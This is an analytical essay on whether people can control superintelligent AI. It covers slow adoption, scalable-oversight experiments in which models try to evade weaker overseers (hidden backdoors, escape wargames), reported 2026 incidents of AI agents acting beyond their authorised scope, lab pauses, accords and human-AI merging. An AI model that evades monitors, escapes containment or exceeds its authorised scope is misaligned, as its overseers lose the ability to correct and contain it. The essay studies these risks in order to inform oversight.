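In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people can stay in control. They say AI methods can improve quickly, but they expect the rest of the world to take decades to adopt them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings, train workers and reorganise production. Hospitals, courts and power companies are even slower to let a new tool make decisions that could kill people, and regulators often prevent them from moving faster.

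If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A system may be very good at planning, but it can't move money or open a dam unless someone gives it access. They therefore want to borrow methods from other fields where people manage machines they can't fully predict: restricting access to what a task requires, monitoring, audits, and automatic cut-offs like circuit breakers. None of these measures needs a perfect harm tester, and most would help even if alignment failed.

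The self-driving car industry offers a counterexample to Vinge's argument about competition, because the companies that took more risks did not win. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise lost its permit in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. Waymo, which expanded more cautiously, is still in business. Customers and governments can punish a reckless company, but only if its accidents are visible and leave someone able to punish it.

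*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. Several of the growth curves for an intelligence explosion do start slowly. The reply argues that because AI is not normal, the United States and its allies must keep control over its direction and must not slow their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. An adversary could use the same argument, so the fear of losing control can lead to a faster race.

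The institutions Narayanan and Kapoor describe are best at controlling what happens after a company releases a product. They would do less about a system that escaped from its developer during testing, before any hospital or court had decided whether to adopt it. Control during testing depends on the developer, who will need help from other AI systems if the AI being tested works faster than people can read.

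Scalable oversight is a set of methods for judging the work of systems more capable than their supervisors. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Researchers have also proposed working in stages, with people checking a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system checking a slightly more capable one, and so on up to superintelligence.

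### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well such supervision works when the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tried to evade a "Guard". Many models played each other in both roles, and each received two Elo ratings, one for guarding and one for escaping. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

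The researchers expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability a player is hopeless, then skill rises in a straight line, and above another level more ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. This pattern appeared in a simple counting game. In the oversight games the researchers mostly found straight lines, which they extended to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer.

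| Game | What the overseer must do | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group through discussion and votes | The overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models have argued | The overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with hidden malicious behaviour | The side trying to escape | 10.0% |
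| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | The overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. In the other games, the overseer failed about nine times in ten. These estimates assume that the overseer uses the best number of stages, and the estimated success rates fall further as the gap grows.

A simple example shows that adding stages helps only up to a point. Suppose the system is 800 points more capable than the overseer, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the rules would favour the overseer by 400 points if both players were equally capable. With a single stage, the overseer is at a 400-point disadvantage and wins 9 per cent of the time. With two stages of 400 points each, every contest is even, and the chance of winning both is 25 per cent. With four equal stages, the chance of winning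 is 76 per cent at each and 33 per cent overall. With eight, the chance at each stage rises to 85 per cent, but the overall chance falls to 27 per cent because there are more chances to fail.

If the rules don't favour an overseer over an equally capable AI, adding stages of oversight makes things worse. Designers should therefore look for tasks in which supervising is easier than cheating, and in which greater intelligence helps the supervisor more than the AI it supervises. Checking a formal proof is such a task, but judging a 30-year economic plan probably isn't.

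The exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers told the models to act as villains, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may act differently. They measured single stages and calculated the rest by assuming that the stages are independent. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, and acting out an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. The hidden behaviour in Backdoor Code was often obvious to humans. More capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but not at hiding them, so the game may understate how well people or machines could supervise code.

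Still, the experiment gives reason to temper the hope that AI can supervise AI. Its success rates of 10 per cent are so far below what people demand of an aircraft that some of its errors would have to be enormous to explain the gap. It also suggests that overseers should be only slightly less capable than the systems they check, which is easier if capabilities rise slowly.

### Pauses, appeals and agreements in 2026

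In 2026, AI agents from leading laboratories acted outside their authorised scope on real systems. This partly supports the case against control, since the agents were far from superintelligent and their developers had meant to contain them. It also exposes a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because slow adoption by customers does not protect against a system in training or testing. But people discovered this and were still able to stop the agents, which is how a gradual transition is supposed to work.

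The laboratories also showed that they could stop their own work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI went further and paused most training and testing that let its most capable models use outside tools, saying it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

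These pauses count against Vinge's claim that competition makes restraint pointless. OpenAI gave up a release even though its rivals could exploit the opening and no law required it to. But a company with a lead of a few months can pause for two weeks and stay ahead, and would probably lose that lead if it paused for two years. Anthropic had explicitly tied pausing to competition in February, when it dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

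Some of the sharpest warnings came from employees. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly accused both companies of risking human extinction in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days and that researchers at Anthropic backed him. Klainerman himself is unimpressed by the prediction of extinction, and finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a similar warning in 2023 and then continued developing AI.

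The paradox mostly disappears if Vinge is right about competition, because someone who thinks superintelligence is terribly dangerous can still want to build it first if they believe a rival will build it anyway. The employees' warnings are therefore better evidence about the race, which they saw from the inside, than about the chance of extinction, since working at a laboratory gives nobody special knowledge of that chance.

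Four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and getting countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This would make sense if competition were the main obstacle, because a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but one that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

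The essay supports the view that people could control the transition if they acted together, but Zuckerberg's answer shows how easily that effort could fail. If four companies slow down and a fifth doesn't, the fifth may set the pace for all of them.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police".

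Auditors could make it harder for a company to hide an accident, which would strengthen the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. However, the accord does not address the pace of AI development. Trump vowed in the same week never to "stifle" AI, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The next day, former employees of AI companies were among those who testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk, but the council has very little power over data centres in other states, such as Texas.

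The United States and China have made less progress, but an agreement between them would matter more, because each government can cite the other as the reason not to slow down. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue.

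A channel of this kind could help the two governments respond to a system that had escaped from either country, and could keep one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not limit what either may build. To agree on a limit, each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Inspectors could look for the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. They would find it much harder to detect a better algorithm running on computers already declared, and progress would come from better algorithms in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

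## Merging as a defence against superintelligent AI

Sam Altman and Elon Musk have given different reasons for thinking that merging could protect people from superintelligent AI.

In his 2017 essay, Altman argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be. He therefore wanted people and AI to form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. He was blunter in a 2016 interview quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, saying that without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

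Musk calls brain interfaces the best defence against a future dominated by AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). The year before, he told Axios that *Homo sapiens* pushed other primates into small patches of jungle and into zoos after becoming much smarter than them, and that AI might do the same to people. The Verge Today's *Elon musk human machine symbiosis self driving cars* quotes him as saying in 2017 that a fast brain interface "maybe solves the control problem". He still held this view in 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* quotes him as saying that a symbiosis could produce "an AI that is better for humanity".

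Vinge had raised the hope that intelligence amplification would be safer, then dropped that hope. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he still listed intelligence amplification among the possible paths and asked how to make the bad versions of the singularity less likely.

None of the three wrote the argument out in full. It seems to need six premises:

1. People will build superintelligent AI, and nobody can prevent it.
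2. If that AI stays separate from people, it will fight them or push them aside.
3. People can merge with machines before that happens.
4. Merged people would keep pace with AI that has no human part.
5. Merged people would still want what people want.
6. They would be the same people who needed protecting.

### Chalmers's four outcomes

David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion by elimination. In *The Singularity*, he listed four options for people in a world with far more intelligent AI and judged each from the standpoint of self-interest.

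| Outcome | What happens to people | Chalmers's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | They die out. | Obviously undesirable |
| Isolation | They have little or no contact with AI, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. | Unattractive to many, because it would cut people off from progress |
| Inferiority | They share a world with AI as lesser beings. | Perhaps unworkable, because AI would be so much faster, and a threat to the significance of human lives |
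| Integration | They become superintelligent themselves. | Much the best |

Altman's bootloader ends in extinction, and Musk's zoo is a form of inferiority. Both men recommend integration.

Chalmers's argument by elimination needs a complete list of options, but his list assumes that superintelligent AI already exists, so it omits the option of not building it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues against that option on the grounds that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It predicts that people will keep their grasp on the world only with the help of new technologies, including a faster fusion of humans and machines. This suggests that stopping AI would have serious drawbacks, but it doesn't show that stopping it is impossible.

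Chalmers's case against being inferior to AI is also partly a matter of taste. He allowed that inferiority might be more attractive if the AI valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still rather be its peer. Someone who preferred to remain an ordinary, well-treated human would not be making a mistake.

Altman argues that if humans were inferior to AI, the two would come into conflict. Animal species compete because evolution shaped them to survive and reproduce, whereas an AI's aims come from its training. Those aims could still clash with ours, since almost any large project needs energy and materials that people also use. But Altman's remedy, a team whose members care about one another, sounds much more like alignment than like an implant. An AI that cared about people would belong to that team without being connected to anyone's brain, and merging would not qualify a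 person who cared about nobody. Altman even counts becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as a form of merging.

Musk's comparison with primates has a similar gap. A gorilla whose brain was joined to a human's might do very well, but the other gorillas would benefit only if it still took their side.

### Whether merging would come in time

Kurzweil expects the first connections between the cortex and simulated neurons during the 2030s, and an extension of "many millions-fold" by 2045. The table compares those dates with four forecasts for AI. Since 1999 he has forecast human-level AI by 2029. The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute.

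| Forecast for AI | Date | Compared with the first connections (2030 to 2039) | Compared with the millionfold extension (2045) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, intelligence explosion | 2027 | AI comes 3 to 12 years earlier | AI comes 18 years earlier |
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | 2029 | AI comes 1 to 10 years earlier | AI comes 16 years earlier |
| Median superforecaster, general AI | 2047 | AI comes 8 to 17 years later | AI comes 2 years later |
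| Median expert, general AI | 2050 | AI comes 11 to 20 years later | AI comes 5 years later |

These forecasts are for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. Superintelligence would come after such AI, which leaves some extra time for merging. That extra time could be anywhere from less than a year to decades, depending on the strength of the feedback loop in AI research.

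Merging would come too late if the fast forecasts, including Kurzweil's own, are right. It would come in time if the slow ones are right, but with only two to five years to spare if people need the full extension to match the AI. The slow forecasts may also be too slow, because the Forecasting Research Institute itself thinks recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

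The dates for interfaces may be too early as well. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Going from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to the million connections at the low end of Kurzweil's range takes ten doublings, which at that pace would take about 70 years, until the 2090s.

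Companies with large budgets might progress much faster than university laboratories did, and Musk expects them to. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in five years. Its record in 2026 was 11.32 bits per second. Neuralink would have to double that speed about every two months to reach a megabit per second by the summer of 2029.

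Merging therefore works as a defence only if AI develops slowly and interfaces develop quickly, which is an unlikely combination. Kurzweil expects AI to do much of the design work on the nanobots. If AI is slow to arrive, the nanobots probably will be too. If it arrives quickly, they may follow soon afterwards, but that would still be too late for a defence.

Chalmers mentioned that integration could happen with AI coming first and enhancement afterwards, perhaps because the AI's designers had made it value our enhancement. This may be the most plausible way for merging to happen. But people would have to trust a superintelligence to operate on their brains, and if they had good reason to do so, they would have little need to merge as a defence against it.

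Altman's later writing makes the timing look worse. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him as saying that "the merge happens slowly", in the same post where he said the takeoff had started. A slow merge is fine if AI also improves slowly. Governments could hold AI back until interfaces caught up, but until then the delay would be protecting people, rather than merging.

### Whether merged people would keep pace

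If the interfaces arrive in time, merged people would compete with AI systems that have no human part, and their own slow human part would hold them back whenever the work had to pass through it.

Even a small handicap in growth matters if the competition lasts. For example, merged people might start with 90 per cent of the world's productive resources and AI systems without a human part with 10 per cent. If the merged people's resources grow by 40 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 50 per cent, the AI systems catch up after about 32 years. If the AI systems double their resources every year, they catch up after about six.

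A person could reduce the handicap by giving the biological part less to do and eventually, as Chalmers expected, giving it up. Competition would push people to do this even if they didn't want to, because those who kept more of their brains would fall behind.

Merged people might respond by outlawing AI that had no human part. They could enforce such a law better than unmerged people, because they could understand more of what the machines were doing. But the law would have to hold everywhere for as long as the handicap lasted, so it would face the same difficulties as an international limit on AI today.

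Musk has another answer, in which people don't need to keep pace with AI. He describes the mind as having layers. The limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and desire, drives people to seek food, sex and comfort. The cortex is capable of far more complex thought, but people spend much of their time using it to satisfy those desires. Phones and computers already form a "tertiary" layer that serves the other two. A superintelligent AI could be a larger version of this layer, with people as its "source of will".

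The comparison with the limbic system and the cortex is appealing because it explains how something slow and simple can direct something much more capable. It is rough neuroscience, since the two overlap and constantly influence each other. The cortex also can't leave the body it shares with the limbic system, and evolution shaped them together for hundreds of millions of years, during which a cortex that ignored hunger would have died with its owner. An AI in a data centre would not depend in this way on the person at the other end of the link. Musk described this arrangement as what might happen "in a benign scenario", so he was assuming that the AI would be willing to serve, which is the assumption merging was supposed to make unnecessary.

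Faster communication wouldn't by itself give a superintelligent AI a reason to keep engaging with people. Musk worries that an AI communicating at terabits per second would get bored with people who communicate at bits per second, because it would be "like talking to a tree". Even if Neuralink reached a megabit per second, the AI would still be a million times faster. Whether a machine abandons slow partners also depends on its aims, just as people who want fruit will wait years for a tree to grow.

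### Who would steer a merged mind

Altman thought in 2017 that the merge had already begun. He wrote that phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel, and that he had been badly addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist. This evidence should worry anyone who expects merged people to keep their own aims, because by his account technology already controlled much of what people did and felt.

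Implants can more directly change what people want. In 2004 doctors in the Netherlands described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease who had electrodes deep in his brain. The stimulation let him move but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Without it, he was calm and rational but bedridden. No setting let him move without becoming manic. The doctors switched the device off and asked him which he preferred. He chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

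His doctors could at least return him to his earlier state and ask him. Someone whose simulated cortex had been part of every thought for ten years would have no earlier state to return to. If the simulated cortex had slowly changed their aims, they would feel that the new aims were their own and would probably defend them sincerely.

Outsiders might change them too. In 2008 American researchers showed that they could reprogram an implanted heart defibrillator by radio and make it deliver a shock. In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers because someone nearby could have tampered with them. A brain extension would also need updates, and whoever could send them might be able to change how millions of people thought on the same day. Criminals, governments, the manufacturer or a hostile AI might do this. Unmerged people are open to propaganda,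 but they can turn it off, and it rarely affects everyone in the same way.

The extension that people attach to their brains might itself be the hostile AI. If it is a capable system with its own aims, connecting it to a brain does not solve the problem of controlling it. Defenders of merging could reply that the extension might instead consist of simulated neurons that learn only from their owner and have no aims of their own. This would be safer, but the neurons would have so little to learn from that they would be less likely to keep pace with an AI. The more capable the extension is, the more the defence depends on having solved alignment first.

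Chalmers thought merged people would be safer than machines if they kept ordinary human aims. People with extended or simulated human brains would probably start with the values of the humans they came from, and we at least understand the flaws in those values. His first maxim for handling the singularity was to build human-based AI first, if possible.

Vinge's worry about "fang and talon" counts against merging as a defence. He thought much of people's deadly competitiveness was unnecessary in the modern world, where losers copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. But winners show this restraint partly because they still need losers as workers, customers and allies, and a merged elite with enough machines might not need anyone.

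Today's AI models resemble people more than Vinge's machine would and less than Chalmers's uploads would, so neither comparison fits them very well. Vinge imagined a mind built from scratch, without our evolutionary history, but today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains both cruelty and ethics. It isn't obvious which of the three would be safest.

People behave well partly because they live among equals who can resist them, and the first superintelligent person would have no equals. Musk hopes to avoid this with what he calls a "democratization of intelligence", in which many people gain it and nobody has a monopoly. If enough people merged with AI at about the same time, they could restrain one another.

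Vinge also recalled a rule he attributed to I. J. Good, which is roughly to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Merged people might have some reason to follow it, since someone more enhanced could always come along later. Vinge loved the idea but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

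### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) that radical enhancement might kill the people it is meant to protect, which would make it a failure as a defence, at least from their point of view. If chips cannot support consciousness, someone who replaced the relevant parts of their brain with them would go on talking and working but experience nothing. Even if the result were conscious, it might be a different person.

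She criticises "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern of information processing, much as a whirlpool is a pattern in water. Kurzweil holds a version of this view, in which the molecules in our brains change all the time and we survive because the pattern continues. If survival requires nothing more, people can move to a computer as long as their pattern moves with them.

Schneider's counterexample comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but when the scan ends he is still in the machine and still ill, while the android starts his new life. He and the android have the same pattern but are two people, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider suggests also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through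 space and time, which the man in the scanner does and the android doesn't.

Chalmers used the same kind of case against uploading. If a scan leaves the original Dave unharmed, it is natural to say that Dave is still the biological man and the upload is someone new. It is hard to see why destroying the original would turn the copy into Dave.

He also gave an argument for the other side. Suppose doctors replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that behave exactly like the neurons they replace. Neither Dave nor his friends notice any change, and after 100 months his brain is wholly artificial. If Dave died during the process, he either died in a particular month or faded gradually. If he died in a particular month, that month's replacement could be divided into smaller steps, down to a single neuron, and it is hard to believe that replacing one neuron with a perfect substitute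 could kill anyone. If he faded, he did so while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.

Chalmers applied similar reasoning to consciousness and concluded that it would probably last throughout gradual uploading. He was reasonably confident that a person would survive this process. He was unsure whether a person would survive sudden destructive uploading, and said he would hesitate before trying it.

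Gradual replacement of the brain's parts may pass even Schneider's test, which requires both a continuing pattern and a continuous path through space and time. The pattern continues, and the path is continuous if the new parts sit where the old ones were. Schneider thought that requiring a continuous path would rule out any kind of uploading, but it seems to rule out only the kinds that involve a jump in space or time.

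None of this shows that people would survive the kind of merging that a defence needs. Chalmers's argument works because each new part does exactly what the old one did, so the new brain offers no added protection against superintelligence. To gain any, Dave would have to change how his mind works, and then he could no longer say that nothing had changed. Schneider considers such changes in *The Future of the Mind*, where someone adds a chip for memory, then another for the internet, and keeps going. She asks at what point that person would stop being themselves.

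Kurzweil would say that people who merge with AI never stop being human. He told Fortune in 2026 that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". Growing up also changes people enormously, and hardly anyone thinks that the child dies in the process. But a child's growth takes many years and ends in a familiar kind of mind, whereas merged people would keep growing. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with the one it had been at the start.

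The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people who worry about survival should care about psychological connection rather than identity. This connection includes memories, intentions and character traits, and the overlapping chains they form. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons dividing a brain and putting each half into a new body. Both resulting people remember the original's life and carry on with the original's plans. They can't both be identical to the original, since they are not identical to each other. Yet Parfit found it absurd to call this as bad as death, when the survival of one half alone would count as success.

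Parfit's view makes duplication much less frightening. Jake could regard the android's life as about as good as his own survival, although this might not console the man dying on the moon. The view is less reassuring about enhancement, because psychological connections can weaken. As a rough illustration, suppose each upgrade preserves 90 per cent of the remaining connections. Fewer than half of the original connections would be left after seven upgrades, and only about 12 per cent after 20. On Parfit's account, a person could lose nearly all of what mattered without there being any moment at which they died.

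In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 54 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and 27 per cent that it is survival. The result doesn't establish which view is right, but such disagreement is a reason to be careful about recommending the procedure to all of humanity.

Someone could want to merge without believing they would survive it. Schneider notes that people who think the self is an illusion might value a world with more intelligence in it, whoever has it. Parents also care about a future they won't live to see. But this is an argument for leaving good successors, and a separate AI with good aims might be one.

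### Access, ownership and the end of biological humanity

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction, objects both to merging and to the people who would run it. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) asks who would own the computers running digital minds and who would be allowed to join. Torres expects billionaires to keep the opportunity for themselves, as they do with gated communities and private bunkers.

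Kurzweil usually replies to such objections that new technology is expensive only while it works badly. The first mobile phones were heavy and expensive, and billions of people now own much better ones. The same may well happen with brain interfaces. But people who got a phone ten years late lost very little, whereas if merging is a defence, people who merge ten years late are unprotected in the meantime. By then, the early users may have decided whether anyone else can join.

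Giving everyone on Earth an implant within ten years would also require about 91,000 surgical robots working day and night, assuming each operation took an hour. If Kurzweil's nanobots worked, they would make these operations unnecessary.

Altman has said that he wants everyone to benefit, and Truthdig quotes his definition of winning, that the "insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us". Torres doesn't believe him, mainly because of a low opinion of technology billionaires. But billionaires could have reasons to share the technology, such as selling it to billions of customers. Even so, if merging is meant to defend all of humanity, it shouldn't depend on the goodwill of the people who sell it.

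Ownership would remain a problem even if everyone could merge with AI. More than 350 blind people received retinal implants from the American company Second Sight, which stopped supporting the device around 2020, when it nearly went bankrupt. They could no longer count on repairs to the implants they used to see. A digital mind would depend on its supplier for everything. Torres imagines immortal rulers who could torture such a mind for ever, because software doesn't age. That is an extreme case, but a mind running on someone else's computer would have no obvious way to leave.

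Torres's most basic objection is that merging would itself be a form of extinction. If people became digital, no members of *Homo sapiens* would remain, so merging would cause the extinction that Altman wants it to prevent. As evidence that Altman is serious about merging, Torres cites his remark that he would love to have his brain uploaded and his decision to sign up with Nectome, a start-up that wants to preserve brains for uploading.

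Torres's interpretation goes further than Altman's essay. Altman counted electrodes and even friendship with chatbots as forms of merging, and he called uploading "the full-on-crazy version". In 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not replace them. His warning about enslavement concerned people and AI. Torres applies it to people who refuse to merge, which Altman did not do in the words Torres quotes.

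"Extinction" can also mean either an AI killing everyone against their will or everyone choosing to change over several generations, which are very different events. The second would end the species without killing anyone, provided that people really survived the change. Torres thinks that would still be a terrible loss, and someone who values human bodies and ways of life for their own sake can reasonably agree.

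Torres accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants, which improve human life without turning people into something else. It is hard to say where improvement ends and turning into something else begins, for the same reason that it is hard to say when Dave would have stopped being Dave. But many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary, and an uploaded mind that merges its memories with a thousand others has clearly become something else.

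The strongest part of their objection concerns choice. They quote Kurzweil's warning that anyone who decides not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If merging is the only way to stay safe, or even to keep a job, a person who dislikes the idea can't freely refuse it. Defenders can reply that superintelligent AI would create the pressure and that merging only offers a way to escape it. Altman and Musk are poorly placed to make this reply, since they are also building the AI.

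### Raising human intelligence first

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued in interviews since 2023 that the world should stop developing more capable AI and use the time to make some people more intelligent by biological means. He hopes these people could solve alignment, which he doesn't expect today's researchers to manage.

The best-studied method is to create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose one by its genes. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the benefit in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the part of intelligence that selection could act on varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

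expected gain = 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

Choosing from 100 embryos would raise the gain only to about 19 IQ points. These figures hold only if geneticists can predict intelligence very well. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing from ten embryos with the predictors available in 2019 would gain about 2.5 points.

An average gain of 11.5 points would not produce a superintelligence, but if it applied to a whole generation and scores kept their usual bell-shaped distribution, about nine times as many people would score above 145. No one would have to risk being uploaded, and these people would still think at human speed and be able to explain their reasoning to others. Their motives would be familiar, and their parents and neighbours would have about 20 years to get to know them before they held any power.

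Vinge's worry about a "sinister elite" would also apply to them, in a milder form, because rich parents would probably get the technology first. Torres might not be satisfied either, because they report that Yudkowsky's happy future is one in which people eventually become digital beings. For him, biological enhancement may only postpone that change until someone knows how to make it safely.

The main difficulty is time. A child born from a selected embryo in 2028 would turn 25 in 2053, later than the median dates for general AI in even the slow forecasts. Editing the genes of adults could be quicker, but intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Nobody can yet safely make that many changes in the cells of a living brain, and many of the variants may have their effect before birth.

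Yudkowsky's plan therefore needs a decades-long halt to AI development, far longer than any company or government has attempted. In that time, slower approaches to alignment might also succeed, and brain interfaces might mature enough for people to test them properly. More intelligent people would not necessarily work on safety, either. A generation with nine times as many exceptional scientists might find a way to build superintelligence on ordinary computers, which would make the halt much harder to enforce.
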